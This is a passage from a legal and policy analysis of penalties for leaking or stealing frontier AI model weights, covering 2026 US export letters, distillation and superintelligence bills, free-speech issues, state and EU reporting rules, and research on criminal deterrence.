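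Anthropic could not identify every foreign user at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone, including Americans. ABC News reported the shutdown the next day in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees to resume work on it. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

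Another developer, apparently OpenAI, held back its new models without any such order. On 26 June it said it was releasing them first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers and officials to cooperate on new releases.

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq finds some factual basis for that risk, given what the models could do, but no precedent for using this power to restrict every foreigner in the world.

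The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software was not an export, because the customer never receives the software. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

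These objections would be weaker if the department sent a similar letter about weights, because sending weights abroad transfers the model itself. The government may therefore be able to restrict a particular model's weights within days, with a 20-year penalty for violating the order. But the department sent the letter to Anthropic, and an employee who leaked the weights could say that she had never seen it.

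### Copying a model through its answers

Congress has paid more attention to distillation than to stolen files. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which concerns "model extraction attacks". The bill defines these as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The person must also have got around access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such use.

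Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of the queries, or from the coordinated use of several accounts. They would have to assess within 180 days which foreign companies and individuals had carried out such attacks. The State Department would publish the offenders' names for up to five years. A committee would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets.

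The bill doesn't make extraction itself a crime. Prison is possible only for someone who wilfully breaks the sanctions, such as an American who keeps doing business with a company whose assets the president has frozen. Congress raised the maximum prison term for such violations from 10 years to 20 in 2006, according to OpenJurist.

The bill's introduction lists weights among the things foreign companies acquire through extraction attacks. But the bill defines those attacks in terms of "querying" a model, so it probably would not cover someone who broke in and copied the file. It would not cover an American employee who leaked the weights, because its sanctions apply only to foreigners.

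The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the House select committee on China went further, asking for extraction to be treated as industrial espionage, with penalties severe enough to deter Beijing, and for cases to go to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

Such cases would be harder to prosecute than thefts of weights. A developer sells its model's answers to the public, so it can't easily claim that each answer is a secret. American trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by studying it. Prosecutors would have to argue that using thousands of fake accounts made the copying improper, even though the imitator saw only what a paying customer could see.

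In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but thinks its definition of a model extraction attack could cover legitimate research. Whether something counts as an attack can depend on a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that companies often change or use to forbid harmless things. Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto collects 50,000 answers from a closed model and trains a small model on them to study why the original refuses some requests. If the terms forbid training on the answers, the student has carried out a model extraction attack under the bill. American officials would probably ignore it, but nothing in the bill would stop them from putting the student on the same public list as DeepSeek.

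Maldonado would sanction only people who combine account fraud with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic work, open-source development and security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against everyone it lists, because much of that evidence would come from the AI companies. She reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously.

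### A ban on building superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause the development of advanced AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, violating either measure could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a new cabinet-level agency would enforce both. The bill faces strong opposition from both parties.

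The proposed ban punishes people for developing AI, so leaking an existing model wouldn't violate it. Someone who trained leaked weights further might violate it, if the resulting model was advanced enough. The ban could also make leaks more damaging. If American companies stopped improving their models, anyone who had stolen the latest one would have the best American model until the pause ended.

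The table applies each proposal and rule to an engineer who secretly sells a frontier model's weights to a Chinese company, and to one who posts them online in protest.

| Proposal or rule | State of mind | Longest prison term | Secret sale | Public posting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's publication ban | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | No | Yes | Recommendation from 2024 |
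| Hawley's export ban | Wilful | 20 years | Yes | Possibly | In a Senate committee in July 2026 |
| January 2025 export rule | Wilful | 20 years | Yes, for the largest models | Probably | Repealed in November 2026 |
| June 2026 letters | Wilful | 20 years | Possibly | Possibly | Lifted after 18 days |
| Model Theft Act | Wilful, for breaking sanctions | 20 years | No | No | Approved by a House committee |
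| Sanders–Casar bill | Not reported | 20 years | No | No | Proposed in September 2026 |

Only Gladstone's proposal would plainly cover the protester, and it would also stop companies from publishing their own models.

### Nuclear secrecy as a model

People who want stricter laws often point to the law on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is stricter than the ordinary classification rules. It makes data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson note in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule would apply even to an undergraduate who worked out a bomb design independently.

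Someone who communicates this data intending to injure the United States or help another country can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe that somebody would use it that way, the maximum is ten years. Receiving the data with the same intent is also a crime. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

Zhang and Henderson think the Act might already cover some weights. If a model had learned how to build a nuclear weapon and people could get the instructions out of it, its weights might count as secret data. A closed model's weights might not count, because its developer can filter the answers, and then only an answer that got past the filter would be secret. A leak would remove the filter, so by this reasoning, weights that a developer could lawfully keep on its servers might become secret data once they leaked.

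Prosecutors would still have to prove what the leaker intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' warnings about their models could serve as evidence of this, at least against the developers. An employee who had read her company's report on nuclear risks would struggle to claim she was unaware of them.

The Act does not cover a model that is dangerous because it can hack or help with biological weapons. Congress would have to create a new category of secret information for such models, and the nuclear system fits AI poorly. A physicist who designs a bomb knows what the drawings are for, but a developer may discover what a model can do only after months of testing. The developer therefore wouldn't know on which day of training the weights had become secret. Congress could avoid this problem by treating the weights from every very large training run as secret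 until tests showed that the model was safe to release.

Nuclear workers also need security clearances, which foreigners generally can't get. A similar rule could disrupt an AI company, as the June letter did when it cut some of Anthropic's staff off from the models they worked on. Congress could create a special clearance for AI workers, but the government would need time to investigate thousands of people.

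The secrecy would also have to end much sooner than it does for nuclear data, some of which has been secret since the 1940s. Freely downloadable models have recently matched the best closed ones within months. Without an expiry date, people could go to prison for disclosing a model worse than one anybody could download.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop people from publishing something. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test associated with that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

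In 1979, a judge found that the government had met a similar test. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, wanted to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger came from how he had combined this information, and the judge blocked publication. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

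The government could ask for the same kind of order if it learned that someone was about to post a frontier model. The order would be useful only while one person had the file, because a court could prevent little once a second person had posted it.

Software also raises the question of whether the First Amendment applies at all. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and sued over export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal court agreed that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel also ruled for him. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, which left no binding decision.

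Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, but not the weights. Engineers write algorithms in a language that other engineers can read, and discuss them in classes and papers. Weights are numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to explain an idea. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that computers run, and say the appeals panel in *Bernstein* declined to protect object code. They probably read too much into the case, since the judges emphasised that they were ruling narrowly on source code.

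If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily restrict the weights, which criminals want most, than the know-how, which may be worth more to a rival state.

The opposite view is that a language model can't be neatly divided into a machine and its speech, because its function is to produce language. People also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has upheld even for foreign propaganda sent by post. Nobody can read weights, but nobody can read the numbers in a digital recording of a song either, and a law against publishing the song would clearly restrict speech.

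The comparison with a song is imperfect because a recording plays what the singer sang, while a model produces text that nobody at the company wrote or chose. A developer may still publish weights partly to communicate with other researchers, who can use them to check its claims. Courts could reasonably decide that publishing weights is partly speech and partly the distribution of a tool.

Even so, the government could win. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, without deciding whether it is speech. In 2008, a federal court in Arizona allowed charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite his argument that code is speech. If a law restricts weights for what the model can do rather than the opinions it expresses, the government needs to show only that the law serves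 an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

A court would be stricter if it thought the law targeted particular content, such as instructions for making a virus. Mark and Scher think the government might still succeed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful legal training for terrorist groups, without proof that any attack was imminent. A licensing system for releases would also need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

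Scher works at MIRI, which has long warned about open release, so the paper's conclusion suits its authors. But they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection, and they think an agency would need new authority from Congress to run such a system.

Companies that want to publish their own models have the best free-speech argument, much stronger than that of an employee who steals her company's weights. The law can punish someone for stealing a file to publish it, just as it can punish someone for breaking into an office to write about what was inside.

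### Journalists and later downloaders

A journalist who receives stolen weights from a source is in a stronger legal position than the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host could not be punished for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a matter of public interest. A reporter who tests a leaked model and writes that it will help people make nerve gas would probably have the same protection, as long as she didn't help steal it.

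The reporter would have much less protection if she also posted the file, and she can tell readers nearly everything that matters about the model without doing so. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but let the government restrict it because anyone could run it. A judge could treat a link to a torrent of leaked weights the same way.

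Lawmakers would find it hardest to write a fair law for people who download the weights after a leak. If possessing the weights were a crime, thousands of curious people could break the law in one weekend. Some might not know what they had, because others would soon rename and retrain the model. The ban would also affect security researchers who wanted to find out which flaws the model could exploit, and it would not stop criminals from keeping their copies.

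Congress could follow the Atomic Energy Act and punish only people who receive the weights intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country. That would protect researchers and hobbyists, but it would do little to slow the spread of the weights, since prosecutors could rarely prove that intent from a download.

### Open-weight development

Critics say a ban on release would end open-weight development, but its effect would depend on which models it covered. A ban covering only models that could help a beginner build a biological weapon would still allow the release of most open models. If it covered every model with dangerous hacking ability, it would probably have applied to GLM-5.3, and developers would have to stop publishing anything close to the frontier.

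A developer would also have trouble showing that its model was safe to publish. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that nobody will find or add one later. If a mistake could send executives to prison, their lawyers would tell them to keep even fairly harmless models closed. Large companies could sell access instead, but a university group that wants to publish a model for other researchers might give up on releasing it.

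American law couldn't easily stop foreign developers from publishing weights. In 2026 the open-weight models that most worried security researchers came from Chinese companies, so an American ban would have kept few dangerous models off the internet and might have driven American businesses to use more Chinese models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

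The evidence of danger is stronger now. The argument about foreign developers would be weaker if Chinese companies also held back their best models, as Zhipu briefly did with GLM-5.3.

Congress could punish leaks without restricting open-weight development by making it a crime to knowingly disclose a powerful model's weights without the owner's permission. Meta could still publish its own models, but an Anthropic employee who leaked Mythos 5's weights would be committing a crime. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the leaker wanted to help a foreign government or make anyone money, and the free-speech objection would be weaker because nobody has a right to give away someone else's secrets. None of the proposals in the table takes this approach. Its main drawback is that a company could still publish an equally dangerous model of its own.

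## Penalties for developers whose weights are taken

An engineer who sells her employer's weights commits a crime, but the employer may be at fault too. It may have let hundreds of people copy the weights without anyone else's approval, or noticed the theft and told nobody. The authorities have to find the engineer and prove her intent to punish her, whereas a regulator knows where the company is and can usually fine it without proving that anyone there intended the leak.

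Lawmakers can require a developer to protect its weights to a set standard and fine it for falling short, even if nobody has stolen anything. They can also require it to report thefts and to publish its own security plan, with a fine for not following the plan. Courts can order it to pay damages to people harmed by the use of a stolen model. American state laws rely mostly on plans and reports, while the European Union also requires adequate security directly.

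### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the repealed export rule. Developers of such models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, the plan must describe how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". If the company doesn't follow its plan, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

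A company's legal risk under SB 53 depends on what it promised, because the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. A company that promises to have two people approve every access to the weights, and then lets engineers skip the second approval, has broken the law, but one that promised less may have complied. If a developer's published plan excludes sophisticated attacks by governments, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does, a theft by Chinese intelligence wouldn't show that the developer had broken its plan.

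The company doesn't have to report every theft either. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or copying them out, is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Financial harm can also make an incident reportable, but only if a single event causes more than $1 billion of it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards that sum. If a spy agency copied all of a developer's weights without causing death, injury or that much financial harm, SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to report it.

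SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone, so a developer that learns thieves are about to use its model to make a weapon seems to have no clear duty under the law to warn anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated the theft of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. As a result, a theft that has hurt nobody probably isn't reportable in New York either. Developers have 72 hours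 to report an incident that qualifies.

Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of whether developers follow their own safeguards. The audits begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). They could matter more for weight security than the size of any fine, because an auditor may find a faulty control before a thief finds it.

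California came close to adopting a much stricter law two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable precautions against theft of their models, including theft by well-resourced hackers, who usually work for states. It would also have required outside audits and reports of safety incidents to the attorney general. A theft of weights that hurt no one could still have counted as an incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

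Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept a requirement to report incidents but dropped the direct duty to prevent theft.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

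If a developer breaks this rule intentionally or through negligence, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power in August 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a fine based on the whole group's revenue could exceed $10 billion.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that its protection is adequate. Signatories must state which attackers they are defending against, including insiders and outside criminals. Like the repealed export rule, the code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

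The AI Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property. The code also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights out of their systems, within five days of learning of them. A theft alone therefore triggers a duty to report, at least for signatories. It doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because even a well-protected company can lose its weights to a good enough attacker. The Commission might also struggle to apply these rules to a research model that the developer never offered in Europe.

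### Proposals in Congress

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which US Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have required developers to follow federal standards "to safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information" or pay up to $1 million a day. Federal cybersecurity officials would have written the standards with the National Security Agency and others.

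That bill also provided for up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who knowingly deployed a model the government had prohibited. It defined deployment as an action by the developer, so a theft wouldn't have counted. A company whose weights were stolen would have faced a daily fine only if it had ignored the standards. The bill did not require developers to report thefts. It covered only models that users in the United States could access, which might have left out unreleased models. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

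In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which followed California's approach but with much larger fines. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan that covered weight security, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The Government Accountability Office would also have assessed whether existing protections for weights were good enough.

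The same two representatives moved the draft's safety rules into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. The bill counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any copying of them out of the developer's systems, as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. This seems to include an employee who opens the weights file without permission out of curiosity and copies nothing. The developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

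The bill would impose a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report, and each further day would count as a separate violation. The same fine would apply to a large developer that broke its own security plan. After an incident at one of the largest companies, officials could also order an extra outside assessment. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order. This power would be of little use against a thief, because an order would bind the developer and people working with it, who might have to stop using the model while the thief continued to use it.

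As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own reporting rules on developers. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By early December the revised bill had two serious rivals: a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

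Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set fines of up to $2 million a day and require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department but override some state rules on the same subject, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

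Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any not passed by early January will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### A theft discovered three weeks late

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a model that cost $500 million in computing to train. The developer's published security plan promises to cap the rate at which data can leave its network. On 1 February 2027, an insider turns off the cap and copies the weights for a foreign government. At nine in the morning on 22 February, the security team finds the cap off and realises what happened. The theft hasn't yet hurt anyone.

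The table shows when the company would have to tell the authorities and the largest fine it could face. It treats the bills that never became law as if they applied.

| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting the theft | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None unless the theft hurts someone | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably none unless it hurts someone | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect in January 2027 |
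| EU AI Act and its code | 27 February | $600 million | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 25 February, 9 a.m. | $1 million a day per violation | In a House committee, with a revision planned |
| Preserving American Dominance Act | None | $1 million a day | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 25 February, if the theft raised the risk of critical harm | $50 million for a first violation | Vetoed in 2024 |

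Under the FRONTIER Act, the company wouldn't owe a late-reporting fine for the three weeks before it learned of the theft, because the time limit for reporting starts only when it learns. It might still owe a fine for breaking its plan, since the cap was off for 21 days. At the maximum rate, that fine would be $21 million. If the company then waited until 7 March to report the theft, it would be ten days late and could owe another $10 million. The total of $31 million is about 0.16 percent of its yearly revenue.

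Lawyers would probably argue about when the time limit began. If monitoring software had raised an alarm on 3 February and nobody read it, the company could say that it didn't learn of the theft until 22 February. The government could reply that the company had the facts for almost three weeks. If the company won that argument, developers would have a reason to check their alarms less carefully.

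If the company's shares trade on an American stock exchange, it must also tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security.

None of these rules requires the company to warn the banks, hospitals and power companies at risk of attack by the thief. The FRONTIER Act would keep the company's report confidential and give Congress only a yearly summary without names. Officials could still warn likely targets privately, and secrecy might help officials monitor the thief.

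The delay matters a great deal if the model has only a short lead. If the lead is four months and the thief starts at once, the formula given earlier implies that almost a third of the extra harm comes in the three weeks before anyone notices. By 25 February the share is just over a third. A 15-day deadline, like the one in the Great American AI Act draft, would let the company wait until 9 March, when half the harm would already be done. A fast reporting deadline helps, but the company would gain more time by noticing the theft sooner.

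### How the fines compare with the cost of security

This developer earns $1 million in revenue about every 26 minutes. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would be only 1.8 percent of its annual revenue. Europe's maximum fine is larger, at about 3 percent, or 11 days' revenue.

Better security could cost far more than the American fines. A team of 200 specialists would cost $100 million a year, assuming $500,000 each. Slower research might cost even more. The developer earns about $385 million a week, so it wouldn't want new security checks to delay its next model.

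A company that cares only about money will pay for better security if

(p − q) × (F + L) > C,

where p and q are the yearly chances of a theft without and with the improvement, F is the fine, L is the company's own loss from a theft, and C is the yearly cost. Suppose the new team would reduce the chance from 10 percent to 4 percent. A certain fine of $1 million after a theft would then justify spending only $60,000 a year, and a certain fine of $600 million would justify $36 million. For the $100 million team to be worthwhile, the fine and the company's own loss would have to add up to about $1.7 billion.

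A company might well lose that much in a public leak, because competitors could offer its model for less. It might lose almost nothing if a spy agency took the weights and kept them secret, since the agency wouldn't compete for its customers. But that kind of theft may do more damage to national security. Fines are therefore most useful against this kind of theft, where the company's own losses give it the least reason to spend on security. However, regulators are also least likely to hear about these thefts. If only half of them come to light, the average fine per theft is half as large.

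Real companies also care about their reputations and government contracts. A developer that hopes to work for the Pentagon might fear the publicity from a $1 million fine much more than the fine itself.

### Suing for damages

A fixed fine bears little relation to the harm a stolen model does. Lawsuits could match what the developer pays more closely to that harm. If thieves used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence and claim its losses from the attack.

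The hospital would struggle to prove its case. It would have to show that the attackers used the stolen model and couldn't have done the same damage with a free one such as GLM-5.3. Attackers rarely reveal which model they used. Courts are also often reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime, although they are more willing to if the company should have foreseen it. Developers' warnings about how their models could be misused would help the hospital show this.

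Damages also stop working as an incentive when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. A developer worth $500 billion can't pay for a pandemic that costs trillions, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, to penalize the developer for the risk it took. He also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the developers' security.

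The Great American AI Act draft would have left people free to bring ordinary lawsuits against developers. The FRONTIER Act would limit lawsuits against the outside organisations that assess the largest developers. If an assessor approved poor security and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the assessor only over deaths or serious injuries, and only if they had strong evidence of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the job without this limit, but it would also give assessors less reason to be careful.

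Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The group also wants agencies to set and enforce formal standards. These could also help victims in court, since a company that ignored a standard would find it harder to claim it had been careful.

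### When the thief is a government

A developer can fairly object that it is the victim of a theft and that a fine adds to its loss. The objection seems stronger if the thief is a foreign government, because people don't usually expect a private company to defend itself against another country's spies.

State hackers often exploit ordinary security mistakes. In 2017 intruders stole the personal records of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a software flaw that its staff could have fixed about two months earlier. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the resulting government and consumer cases, and the United States later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Any criminal could have used the same flaw, so the military's involvement made little difference to Equifax's fault.

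A fine is much harder to justify if the company did everything it reasonably could. A company can't intercept a foreign ministry's messages to find out which of its engineers the ministry has approached, or read the classified reports that would tell it which attacks to prepare for. In a 2024 study, RAND expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5, its highest security level. A company fined for falling short of SL5 without that help could have avoided the fine only by not building frontier models.

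It would be fairer to fine companies only for failures they could have prevented. It would be reasonable to require developers to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, roughly SL3, at their own expense. If the government wanted protection against the best foreign spies, it would have to share intelligence, help to vet staff and perhaps send its own hackers to test the defences. The Preserving American Dominance Act would have partly met this need. Companies would have known from its standards what the government expected, and the government's standards institute could have offered technical assistance, but the bill didn't require anyone to help.

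Detailed standards also go out of date, because attackers change their methods faster than officials rewrite rules. A company may also stop looking for weaknesses once it has met every requirement. A duty to take "adequate" or "reasonable" precautions adapts more easily, but the company cannot know in advance what a regulator will accept after a theft.

### Reasons to hide a theft

A large fine for weak security can also give a company a reason to hide a theft. Suppose the company in the example expects a $600 million fine if it reports the theft, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the theft will be discovered if it doesn't. Staying silent would then cost it an average of 0.2 × ($600 million + X), where X is the extra penalty for concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if X is above $2.4 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, the company would have to hide the theft for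 more than six years to owe that much.

If employees were free to speak up and that raised the chance of exposure to 80 percent, an extra penalty of $150 million would be enough. SB 53 protects employees who disclose safety concerns. The draft Great American AI Act would have given workers their jobs back, with double back pay, if their company punished them for reporting a violation of federal AI law.

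Executives may also face prosecution. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a 2016 breach in which hackers copied the data of millions of users and drivers. He received three years of probation. An executive who remembers that case may insist on reporting a theft even if hiding it would be cheaper for the company.

The Pentagon requires its contractors to report a cyberattack that affects sensitive defence information within 72 hours, but its rules don't allow officials to treat a reported attack, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security. Officials can still investigate, and a contractor that lied about its protections can face a fraud suit. The same approach could work for AI developers. A developer that promptly reported a theft would know that the report alone couldn't cost it $600 million, but it could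 still be fined if investigators found that it had left its weights unprotected.

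## Whether severe penalties would prevent leaks

Most of the proposed AI crimes would carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret. Research on ordinary crime suggests that doubling a long sentence prevents much less crime than increasing the chance of being caught. Nobody has studied whether the same is true of people who leak model weights, but there are reasons to think it mostly is.

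### Chance and severity

The theory of deterrence goes back to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. They argued that punishment deters more crime when it is more certain, more severe and quicker, as Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, explain. Economists often combine certainty and severity into one number:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × length of the sentence

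A 2 percent chance of 20 years in prison is an expected penalty of 0.4 years. A 20 percent chance of five years is an expected penalty of one year, so the shorter but likelier sentence should deter more people. With a 2 percent chance of prison, courts would have to impose 50-year sentences to reach the same expected penalty. The expected penalty also depends on the sentence courts impose, which may be far below the maximum. Linwei Ding, for example, faced up to 70 years and received just under one year.

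People who are arrested also lose their jobs and reputations, whatever sentence follows. Suppose an engineer thinks losing her career would be as bad as six years in prison. With a 2 percent chance of arrest and a ten-year sentence, her expected loss is 0.02 × (6 + 10), or the equivalent of 0.32 years in prison. Doubling the sentence raises it to 0.52 years, but doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 0.64, because she would also be twice as likely to lose her career.

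People also tend to care less about the distant future. If each year of prison matters about 10 percent less than the one before, a sentence of S years feels like (1 − e^(−0.1S))/0.1 years. Ten years then feels like 6.3 and 20 years like 8.6, so doubling the sentence makes it feel only 37 percent worse.

Few people know their real chance of arrest. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so a small change in a low perceived risk can greatly affect behaviour. If so, one well-publicised arrest at an AI company might deter more people than a new law that few of them have read.

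### What criminologists have found

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, Nagin attributes this effect specifically to the chance that the police will catch them. He finds little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

He gives most weight to five studies. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a similar group with only one serious conviction. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people turning 18, when they become subject to adult courts, found no convincing drop in crime. In the fifth study, an experiment with people who hadn't paid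 court fines, many paid when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) found considerable evidence that policing and good jobs reduce crime, but far less that severe sentences do. A paper from the research company NSI (2025) ranks the certainty of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. *The Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (Przybylski, Maki and colleagues, 2022) found that sentences of ten years or more deter violent crime modestly at best. It adds that researchers have not rigorously compared ten-year sentences with 20-year ones, the comparison that matters most for the proposals on AI.

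Some evidence suggests that more severe penalties deter crime. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early and warned them that anyone who reoffended would also serve the rest of the old sentence. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, researchers found that each 10 percent increase in the threatened sentence went with 7.4 percent fewer convictions. But the prisoners with shorter threatened sentences had also spent more time in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

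This research is hard to apply to model weights because most of it concerns common crimes such as robbery, often by young men acting on impulse. An AI engineer planning to sell weights would have months to think, and might consider the length of the sentence more carefully than a robber would, but the reward could be large enough for her to risk a long one. Severe penalties may also have almost no effect if punishment is very unlikely, as Mears and Stafford point out, and someone who quietly copies a file may have little reason to expect an arrest.

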